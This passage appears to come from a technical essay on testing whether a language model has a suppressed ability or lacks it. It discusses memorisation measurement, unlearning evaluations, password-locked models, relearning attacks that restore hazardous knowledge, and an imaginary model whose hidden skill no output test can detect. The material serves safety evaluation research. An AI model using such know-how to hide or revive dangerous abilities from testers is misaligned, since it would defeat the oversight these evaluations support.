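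The compute required depends on the type of intervention. Steering requires no training, so 10,000 independent draws take little more compute than 10,000 ordinary answers. If all of them are clean, the average probability over μ and D is at most 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Fine-tuning requires a new training run for each independent draw. If a run uses 128 examples once each, and training on a text takes about three times as much compute as reading it, then 10,000 runs take as much compute as reading 3.8 million texts. Reinforcement learning on the scale of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, at 32,000 attempts per run, would require 320 million attempts for 10,000 runs.

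Taking many answers from a few modified models can't replace testing a broad sample of modified models, just as repeating a few prompts many times can't replace testing a broad sample of prompts. Importance sampling could reduce the number of samples needed by favouring interventions that seem likely to produce the behaviour and reweighting the results, but it could miss a kind of intervention, just as it can miss a form of answer.

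Even a good estimate would be an average over interventions, and an attacker will look for the best one. As with single prompts, an intervention with probability μ(t) can produce the behaviour at most 1/μ(t) times as often as the average. This bound is useless for one particular steering vector out of a continuous range, but it is useful for a short list. Suppose a company sells 1,000 fixed fine-tuning options and wants each to give fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000. With equal weights, the average must be below one in 10 million, which takes about 30 million answers with no harmful ones among them to establish. That is 30,000 answers per option, the same number needed to test each option separately.

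## Whether output probabilities can tell an absent ability from a suppressed one

If the unmodified model's outputs showed whether it had a suppressed ability, testers would not have to try thousands of interventions to find out. A low probability alone can't show this, because refusal training and ignorance both make a behaviour rare. But if a probability is much higher than an ignorant model would give, even a tiny one is evidence that the model has learnt something.

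### How a tiny probability can reveal knowledge

Suppose a model's training data included a company's secret 20-digit number, which a computer had generated at random. When a user asks for the number, the model gives the correct digits a probability of 10^-8, so someone who asked a thousand times would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing it. A model that had not been trained on the number would guess it with a probability of 10^-20. The first model is therefore a trillion times more likely to print the secret. The number contains about 66 bits of information, and the first model supplies about 40 of them.

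Luck can't plausibly explain the difference. The model's probabilities for all 20-digit numbers add up to at most 1, so at most 10^8 of the 10^20 numbers can have a probability of 10^-8 or more. If the model hadn't learned the secret, the chance that the secret would be among them is at most one in a trillion.

The argument also works for other kinds of text. Let r(y) be the probability that some process unconnected with the model generates the text y, and let p(y) be the model's probability for y. The average of p(y)/r(y) over texts from that process is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality

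Pr over y ~ r of [ p(y)/r(y) ≥ k ] ≤ 1/k.

The evidence is this ratio, not p(y) itself. If the secret had only eight digits, guessing would give a probability of exactly 10^-8. A tester who checks many secrets needs a higher ratio, because with a million candidates the chance that at least one reaches a ratio of k by luck can be as high as a million divided by k.

Developers can set up such a test by inserting a unique sequence, called a canary, into the training data and then ranking it against other candidates by the model's probabilities. Hayes and colleagues describe this method, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. If the developer picked the canary at random from a million candidates and the model learnt nothing about it, the canary has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first.

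### Memorised text and its controls

A random number has no pattern, so its reference probability is known exactly. The reference probability of ordinary prose is harder to determine, because a model can partly predict sentences it has never seen. Picking 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would reproduce a given 50-token passage with a probability of 10^-235. Any fluent model would assign that passage a probability more than a hundred orders of magnitude higher, even if it came from a novel published yesterday. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues that a claim of memorisation is valid only relative to a baseline of general predictability, and that comparing language models to a monkey at a typewriter is a mistake.

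Hayes and colleagues measured such a baseline. They gave Pythia 2.8B the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is in the model's training data, and calculated the probability p that it would generate exactly the next 50 tokens.

Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the continuations, and top-k sampling could reproduce up to 9.04%, given enough attempts. As a control, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 unseen emails from a 2007 spam collection. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. To reach that 90% chance, an email needs a probability of at least about 5 in a million on each attempt.

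Clearing this bar therefore multiplies the odds that the model trained on an email by about 15. Falling short lowers them by only 4%, because the model would rarely reproduce even the emails it had trained on. Spam differs from office correspondence, so some of the gap may come from style. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, calibrated claims depend on how well the controls match the text under test.

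Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured the same kind of probability for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection that several developers used for training. They tested a 50-token passage starting about every ten characters in each book, and counted it as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. A model has to give each token a probability of about 87% on average to reach that threshold.

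The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that cleared a stricter threshold of 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books, so a model can memorise almost none of a text it trained on. Cooper and colleagues, however, recovered a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B by prompting it with only the start of the book's first sentence.

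They checked the threshold in two ways. First, they tested Phi 4, which its developers did not train on whole copyrighted books. Only widely copied passages, such as Bible verses and part of a speech by Barack Obama, had probabilities above the threshold. Second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models were trained. In one of these books, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 10^-16, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

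*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) considers new books a cleaner control than a different model. Two models differ in many ways besides their training text, so a gap between them can have other causes. The paper also criticises a study that gave each model 100 chances to produce short matches, because such a generous procedure will find some matches in any text.

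The gap between 10^-16 and 0.1% matters for claims of absence because a passage with a probability of 10^-9 would fail Cooper and colleagues' threshold, yet be millions of times likelier than anything in their control. They accept that their method undercounts memorisation, and say that a lower threshold would need many more controls. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* calls a text extractable only if it clears a calibrated threshold and a user could produce it within a realistic number of queries. The second condition is about practical risk, so a text can fail it and still be in the weights.

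The prompt also affects how much memorized text a test can detect. Cooper and colleagues' threshold identified about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The weights were the same, so the lower figure was due to the shorter prompts. For the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the share stayed at zero even with longer prompts, apart from the copyright notice. A tester can therefore sometimes distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge using outputs alone, by adding context and checking whether the probability rises more than it does for controls.

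Exact matching also misses near copies, such as a passage reproduced with one comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* therefore searches for the model's most likely continuations and keeps those within a set distance of the original. Their combined probability is a lower bound on the chance of a near copy. Cooper and colleagues note that such a search can often recover a near copy in one attempt even when the exact text has a probability of only about 0.1%.

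### Sampling from models that were meant to forget

Unlearning is a more direct test, because the developer has tried to remove knowledge that the model certainly had. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, studied a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. The knowledge appeared to be gone under greedy decoding, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak was above 10%.

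A small sample can also produce a high bound, and the keyword test has no reference model. Asked who Harry Potter's best friends are, a model not trained on the books might sometimes write "Ron", because it is a common name. Correct answers would show leftover knowledge only if the tested model gave them more often than a model not trained on the books.

Scholten and colleagues also used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, which avoids most of this difficulty. A model can learn facts about an invented author only by training on them, so a copy from before that training would be a good reference. They drew 1,024 answers to a single question and scored each by its word overlap with the correct answer. Pairs of unlearned models that scored the same under greedy decoding had clearly different ranges of scores under sampling.

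For partial leaks, they calculate a ceiling on the chance that an answer reveals more than a share x of the correct text. At confidence 1 − α, it is

(share of the n sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

With 1,024 answers and 95% confidence, the second term is 3.8%, so the ceiling can't fall below that even if no answer leaks.

Scholten and colleagues' remedy makes leaks much rarer, but it doesn't require the weights to lose the underlying facts, so rarer leaks don't show that the knowledge is gone. They train the model to put most of its probability on one answer to each question about the material it was meant to forget, which rewards a narrow range of answers. They also turn off random sampling when the model is confident, which only changes how the software picks tokens.

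### Why identical outputs defeat the test

If suppression were perfect, no ratio of output probabilities could detect it. Imagine a model that calculates its token scores as

score = b(x) + g × s(x),

where b(x) gives ordinary scores for the input x, s(x) adds what a dangerous skill would contribute, and g is a single weight. Let g be zero. A second model has the same b(x) and no s(x) at all. The two give every text the same probability after every prompt, so the ratio between them is exactly 1 everywhere. Yet setting g to 1 gives the first model the skill at once. Fine-tuning can also change g quickly, because the effect of g on the training loss depends on s(x), which the model already calculates. The second model would have to build s(x) from nothing.

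Even a perfect estimator of tail probabilities would return the same number for both models, because the quantity it estimates is a probability of outputs. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate this quantity from a network's internal structure, but that would not change the result. An analyst who examined the weights to make the estimate might notice s(x), but the estimate itself would not show it.

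Password-locked models are less extreme, because at least one input brings out the hidden skill. A perfect estimate over inputs that include the password could therefore exceed the rate at which a harmless model shows the skill by accident. While g is zero, no input produces the skill, so widening the input distribution does not help to detect it.

Nobody trains models with such a switch, and real suppression might always leave some trace in the outputs. Whether training can come close to the imaginary case is an experimental question.

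### Copying a model that never learnt the skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in two settings in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In each, they trained one model on a skill to keep and a skill to hide, and another, the oracle, on similar data without examples of the skill to hide. The oracle is close to an ideal reference model because they controlled all its training data.

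| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Skill to hide | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Parameters per model | 100 million | 300 million |
| Training of the skilled model | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of all four operations and English text |
| Training of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of addition, subtraction and English text |
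| Data for the relearning test | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text |

The arithmetic data mixed equations such as "36 / 9 = 4" with short word problems. Addition and subtraction used whole numbers from 1 to 50, and multiplication and division used numbers from 1 to 20. Before any attempt to hide a skill, the skilled model solved about 87% of both kinds of problem.

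Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy the oracle, one starting from the skilled model and the other from random weights. Training reduced the KL divergence from the oracle's next-token distribution to the student's at each position in a text. The texts covered both skills, so on Korean text the students were trained to match the predictions of a model that had never been trained on Korean. In both settings, the divergence approached zero for both students. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account by one of the researchers, calls the students behaviourally equivalent to the oracle.

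Finally, the researchers taught the hidden skill to all three models. They trained each model for 500 steps at ten learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and measured progress every five steps. At each measurement, they compared the models by the best result any learning rate had reached, which represents an attacker who picks the best setting.

The student that began as the skilled model learnt Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the oracle or the student that began with random weights. Those two learnt slowly, at nearly the same speed. The order was the same at every learning rate. Both students had copied the same teacher closely, so a tester who saw only their typical outputs would have had little reason to treat them differently.

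*Bitter Lessons* attributes the gap to the starting weights. A network that has learnt Korean has internal structure that many of its predictions use. Training it to imitate an ignorant model only changes how this structure affects the output, and further training on Korean reconnects it to the output. The student that started from random weights never built the structure, because matching the oracle's predictions didn't require it.

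Another possible cause is that the first student had trained for longer. It had already seen two billion tokens in the language setting before it began to copy the oracle, and longer training might help a network learn anything. A third student could test this by learning English and some unrelated language, copying the oracle just as closely, and then learning Korean. If it also learnt Korean quickly, longer training would explain much of the result, but if it learnt slowly, the first student's advantage would come from its earlier training on Korean.

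The experiment also favours fast recovery because half of the skilled model's training data was Korean. Dangerous knowledge makes up a tiny part of an ordinary training set and may leave much weaker structure. The models were very small too. The result is still a strong counterexample to the idea that matching the outputs of a model that never learned a skill amounts to removing that skill. It doesn't establish how often such matching fails to remove a skill in large models, or support the broader suspicion in *Bitter Lessons* that no efficient method can robustly remove a skill after training.

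### Could small differences have revealed the skill?

Because KL divergence is an average, it can be close to zero even when two models give one particular output very different probabilities. Suppose an ignorant model gives every 20-digit number the same probability, while an informed one gives the secret number 10^-8 and spreads the rest evenly. The KL divergence from the first to the second is only about 10^-8 nats, although their probabilities for the secret differ by a factor of a trillion. A tester who knows the number can find this ratio with a single pass of the network, but one who compares random answers would need around 100 million of them to see the secret once.

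The same could be true of the arithmetic student. Suppose the oracle gives the correct product a probability of 1% and the student that began as the skilled model gives it 2%. The divergence at that token is about 0.003 nats. If one token in a hundred is such an answer, the average divergence rises by 0.00003 nats, too little to see on a training curve. Lee and colleagues' evidence of a close match therefore does not rule out that correct answers remained slightly more probable in the student than in the oracle.

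Researchers could look for this advantage directly. For each of 10,000 new multiplication problems, they would calculate

ln(student's probability of the correct answer / oracle's probability of it)

and subtract the same quantity for a plausible wrong answer. If the result varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 1, its average would have a standard error of 0.01, so even a 3% advantage for correct answers would stand out. Students with random starting weights would be the control, because any imperfect copy differs from the oracle somewhere. Several runs of each kind would show how large those ordinary differences are.

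The researchers would repeat this at several stages of the copying and compare the advantage with the speed of relearning. If the advantage disappeared while relearning stayed fast, the weights would still hold a trace of the skill that no longer showed in the outputs. If every fast learner kept a measurable advantage, a careful test of outputs could have detected the hidden skill in this setting. The researchers should also try prompts unlike the copying data, such as a list of solved multiplications before the question, because the students learnt to match the oracle only on ordinary training text.

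In another experiment, Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to the skilled models, then trained new models with random weights to copy the unlearned models' outputs. The copies relearnt the hidden skill more slowly than the unlearned models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. They had not absorbed enough from the outputs to recover the skill quickly, but the outputs may still have contained traces of it. A statistical test aimed at correct answers might detect a signal too faint to teach a new model much.

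The copies that resisted relearning least came from a model that still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division after unlearning. Copies of a model that another method had reduced to 1.3% accuracy resisted better. Lee and colleagues attribute weaker results of this kind to poorer initial unlearning, which fits the idea that visible remnants of a skill can pass to a copy.

Crude suppression can also make correct tokens less probable than they would be under random guessing. One method trained the language model to do badly on Korean, raising its average loss from 3.5 to 35.1 nats per token. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would give about 12.5. The much higher loss suggests that something has pushed the model away from Korean, but the model might simply be assigning high probability to nonsense. If it gave correct tokens lower probability than equally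 common wrong ones, that would be evidence of knowledge, much as a score of zero on a long true-or-false test suggests that the candidate knows the answers.

A tester can therefore treat an unusual ratio as evidence that an ability is present if suitable controls don't show the same pattern. Even with an ideal reference model, a ratio near one is evidence against a hidden ability only to the extent that the tester has reason to think such an ability would have affected the measured outputs.

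## Whether fine-tuning reveals a behaviour or teaches it

A tester who finds no trace of an ability in a model's outputs can fine-tune the model and see whether the ability appears. If it does, the training may have put it there, since enough training can install almost any behaviour. Even a network with random weights would learn to write working exploits from enough examples, but that would not show that the random weights had contained the skill.

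Successful fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model already had an ability when the same training would rarely succeed on a model that lacked it. If 10,000 examples would bring 90% of models without the ability up to the target score, success multiplies the odds that the ability was already there by at most 1.1. If a single example would do so for only 1% of them, the factor can be as high as 100. Taylor and colleagues explain that the blue team in the auditing game trained on a single example for this reason. But an honest model also improved, and the team trusted the method less afterwards.

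### Training a reference model on the same data

The most direct check is to give a reference model the same training and compare the learning curves. If both models need 5,000 examples to reach a score of 60%, the training probably taught the behaviour to both. If the tested model needs only 20, it started out closer to the behaviour. Lee and colleagues could make this comparison cleanly because they had trained an oracle without the hidden skill. Training such an oracle for a full-size model would take too much compute. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes comparison with a retrained model as the gold standard of classical unlearning, but describes the retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models.

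Testers therefore have to use substitutes that differ from the tested model in more than the ability in question. The crudest substitute is a network with random weights. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted the open model Olmo3-7B to grade-school mathematics problems. Their best score was 67.6% with the pretrained weights and 1.1% with random ones. The adaptation data could not teach the skill to a network with random weights, but that network hadn't been trained on English either, so the gap doesn't show that the pretrained model could already do the mathematics.

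A smaller model of the same family is a closer match. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, although their validation loss improved. The paper concludes that the training elicits an ability only large models have. But large models may also learn more from each example, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

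The tested model can also serve as its own reference. To test a model after unlearning, the tester could invent facts in the same style as the removed ones, select those to which the model assigns the same low probability, and train one copy of the model on each set. If the removed facts take 50 steps to learn and the invented ones take 500, the model has kept some knowledge of the removed facts. This design would suit facts better than skills, because inventing a new skill of equal difficulty is hard.

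### Testing on facts that the training left out

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) see the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with measuring relearning speed. They instead train on some of the removed facts and test on others that the training could not have taught.

They first define what removal would mean. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learnt that date. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

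I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ the weights after training on it and U the unlearning process. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. A developer applies unlearning to a set of facts unrelated to one another. An attacker then retrains the model on a random part of the set, T, and measures its accuracy on the rest, V. Retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but it can't supply the answers in V.

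Each question set in the experiments had five groups of 157 questions, four for retraining (628 questions) and one for the test. Llama 3 8B had learned the facts in its original training, and they covered dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge. One unlearning method trained the model against the facts, another disrupted its activations on the topic, and a third trained it on wrong answers. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions.

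The measure was the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining.

The original model gets the same training so that improvements in answering multiple-choice questions affect both models' scores. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the information had still survived. For example, if the original scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, which is 81% of the way from the 25% expected from guessing to the original's score.

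The argument fails if answers in V can be inferred from T. Deeb and Roger checked this with randomly generated birth years, which an untrained model can't have seen. After retraining on T, such a model scored 31.2% on V. That is a little above guessing, but it is the best result from several training settings.

The result was different when Deeb and Roger taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. The original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35%, close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Tests on facts taught by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

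They also tested the attack on a model in which they had deliberately hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, reaching 98% accuracy, and then suppressed some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. The facts had stayed in the first half, which the suppression left unchanged, so retraining recovered them rather than teaching them again.

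Failing to recover V is weaker evidence than recovering it, because if a model hid each fact by a separate mechanism, unlocking T would not unlock V. The method also doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practice on one half of a skill helps with the other half. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, for example, transfer between tasks could combine unlocking with ordinary learning.

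### What later tests found

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies the same principle to harmful knowledge, memorised text and particular words, using relearning data that contains no direct information about the test questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 result from Łucki and colleagues, who took a model that scored 29.9% on hazardous biology after unlearning and trained it on five samples of material it was supposed to keep. Its score rose to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five samples on other subjects can hardly have taught the model the answers to several hundred biology questions.

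Feng and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on some questions can improve its answers to supposedly unrelated ones. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the TOFU dataset of invented authors, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the facts needed to answer them. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the questions. Without this control, a tester could have mistaken the gain for recovered knowledge.

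*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that emphasising keywords in a prompt revives supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining the model, unless the unlearning was so destructive that the model forgot much else too. The keywords are already in the question, so emphasising them shouldn't supply the answer. However, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still finds it hard to tell whether a model has forgotten something or merely suppresses it under the narrow conditions of current tests.

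### How much information a test puts in

Feng and colleagues propose that testers state an "injection budget", a limit on the information a test may add. They apply the idea to an attack that raised accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55% with one optimised prompt of 100 tokens. With 32,000 possible tokens, the prompt has room for

100 × log2(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the correct option for 55% of the questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt alone could therefore have contained enough information to produce the score.

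Although the prompt had room for 1,500 bits, it may have contained far less information about the answers. The attackers optimised it on fewer than ten questions, whose correct options amount to less than 20 bits. More information could have come from the original model, because the optimisation also pushed the unlearned model's activations towards the original's. Feng and colleagues raised a model's score from 39.9% to 53.8% with a prompt they had optimised on a copy trained on the test answers. The model had undergone no unlearning. The prompt may have injected knowledge, but it may also have drawn out knowledge that the ordinary questions missed.

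A better count would include only the information that the model takes from the data and can use on new questions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their definition uses an imaginary sender, who has a list of questions and answers, and a receiver, who has only the questions. Each has a copy of the starting model. The sender transmits the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, where an answer with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and use the updated model for the next one.

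The total cost includes uncertainty that no amount of training removes. To exclude it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model. For n training examples,

EDL = Σ log2(1/p_(i−1)(y_i)) − n × L,

where p_(i−1)(y_i) is the probability of the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average cost per new answer. The difference is the excess description length (EDL), in bits.

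Suppose each question has 16 possible answers, so an answer takes 4 bits to encode if the model is guessing. Model A can already do the task but hasn't identified what the tester wants, and its first four answers take 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits. Model B has to learn the task, and its first four answers take 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 3.8 bits.

| | A, 4 examples | B, 4 examples | B, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
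| Cost of the training answers | 6 bits | 15.5 bits | 250 bits |
| Cost per new answer afterwards | 0.5 bits | 3.7 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Amount to subtract | 2 bits | 14.8 bits | 50 bits |
| EDL | 4 bits | 0.7 bits | 200 bits |

Model A absorbs 4 bits, and model B needs 200 to reach the same performance. The models have to be compared at equal performance. In the middle column, after four examples, B has a lower EDL than A only because it has learnt almost nothing. If the training answers are random, neither model can learn anything that helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts.

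### Why one example can be enough

Suppose a model has eight equally likely rules for answering a kind of question, and each gives a different answer to the first question. The correct answer takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the right rule. If the rules would also have given different answers to each of the next 1,000 questions, knowing the right one saves 3,000 bits on those questions. Donoway and colleagues use the example "What is 2 + 2?", which could reasonably be answered with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One example can show a model which kind of reply the tester wants, but isn't enough to teach it to add.

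A yes-or-no label can supply many bits about the rule, as Donoway and colleagues also argue, but only when the label is surprising. If one of the eight rules predicts "yes" and seven predict "no", a "yes" supplies 3 bits and identifies the rule, while a "no" supplies 0.19 bits and leaves seven possible rules. The average is 0.54 bits, and it can't exceed 1 bit for any yes-or-no label. A full worked solution can convey much more because it contains many tokens.

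When fine-tuning teaches a task with many separate parts, the average amount of generally useful information the model absorbs per example can rise before it falls. Suppose the task has 100 equally common parts, and seeing one example of a part reduces the bits needed for every later question about it by Δ. Ten examples help with only about a tenth of new questions, so the model absorbs an average of 0.05Δ bits per example. In Donoway and colleagues' formula, this average peaks at 0.30Δ after about 179 examples, then falls as the examples become repetitive. If the model already has the ability, the average should fall from the start.

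Their experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories found these two patterns in arithmetic and reasoning tasks. When the researchers first taught a model multiplication in ordinary operator notation, a later multiplication task changed from teaching to elicitation and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled what the model had already learnt. Shuffling the answers reduced the EDL to almost zero. Training only a small set of parameters began to work markedly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, but at more than 1 bit for teaching. *Bits That Count* extends the comparison to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following.

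The earlier *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how much information fine-tuning could add by training only a few parameters. Training 100 parameters closed up to half the performance gap. If each takes 16 bits, they can hold at most 1,600 bits. That seems far too little to teach general reasoning from scratch, but it is more than enough for a secret 20-digit number, which takes about 66 bits. Counting bits is therefore more useful for broad skills than for facts, which are best tested with held-out facts.

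The count must also include help that the model receives while answering. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improved its answers by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. Ten bits or fewer closed 23% to 72% of the gap between them on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But 2 bits are enough to identify the answer to a four-option question. If each of 1,000 problems needs ten new bits, the total is 10,000 bits, whereas an example that selects the right rule needs to supply its bits only once.

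EDL depends on the training method, so a poor learning rate can distort the comparison. Donoway and colleagues have developed it only for training on examples with known answers. It also averages over the test questions, so a dangerous rule that saves 3 bits on 1% of them improves the average by only 0.03 bits. A tester should therefore measure the dangerous task separately.

### Cases between hidden and missing

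A model may have only part of the information a behaviour requires. In the earlier example of the secret number, completing the model's knowledge would take about 27 bits instead of 66. The number is absent in that the model will practically never print it, but by Deeb and Roger's definition the information is still there. A claim of absence therefore has to specify a level of performance, such as printing the whole number in one attempt out of ten.

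Other models have the knowledge but don't answer in the expected format. The first few fine-tuning examples teach them the format, so their scores may jump before they learn anything about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand. A multiple-choice score can instead overstate what a model can do. After Feng and colleagues' prompt attack, the unlearned model scored 53.9% when choosing a letter but 26.3% when writing the answer. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model lacks the knowledge because it fails in one format, or that it could write usable instructions because it picks the correct letters.

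The hardest case is a skill for which the model already has most of the parts. Suppose a task needs 100 separate pieces of knowledge and the model has 95. It fails on every prompt that leaves out the other five, so the complete skill is absent under the definition used here, and training that supplies them teaches something new. But an attacker would need to teach the model only those five pieces. A developer who certifies that the skill is absent is correct, but the certificate is almost useless unless it includes a figure for how little is missing.

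### Relearning cost

A tester can report how much training a model needs to reach a given score, instead of classing a behaviour as "present" or "absent". The unit might be examples, training steps, computation or bits. For instance, a developer might state that the model stayed below 30% on a test of dangerous knowledge after training on any of several sets of 100 examples, and that a reference model without that knowledge learnt at about the same speed. Readers could then compare the amount of training with the resources of the attackers they have in mind.

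Vergara-Browne and colleagues formalise one such measure as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score when it has access to the model's weights. The program includes any prompt, training data or new parameters, in compressed form. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model to 72.2% on the grade-school mathematics test. The much smaller SmolLM3 needed programs of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. After the developers trained these models further, programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved their scores. That training had included examples from the test's training set, which may explain part of the drop in program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find no principled length at which a skill starts to count as already present.

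Lee and colleagues provide a way to raise the cost by degrees. They mix a model's weights after unlearning with random noise,

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × noise,

and then train the damaged model to reproduce its earlier outputs. A larger α destroys more of the hidden structure but makes the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

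The amount of fine-tuning a tester needs to produce a behaviour is only an upper limit, since a better attacker may need less. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a defence meant to make fine-tuning harder, by trying many learning rates and training lengths. They eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who had tried only one setting might have overestimated how much fine-tuning it takes to recover knowledge the model still had.

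The amount of training needed to relearn a behaviour also can't be calculated from the behaviour's probability. Each text had the same probability under both imaginary models in the previous section, although one model needed a single changed number to gain the skill and the other needed to learn it from nothing. A more probable behaviour can even be harder to train. A program that guesses random four-digit codes succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and training on old codes won't help it guess new ones. A model that refuses to write a recipe may produce it once in a billion attempts, then every time after training on one example.
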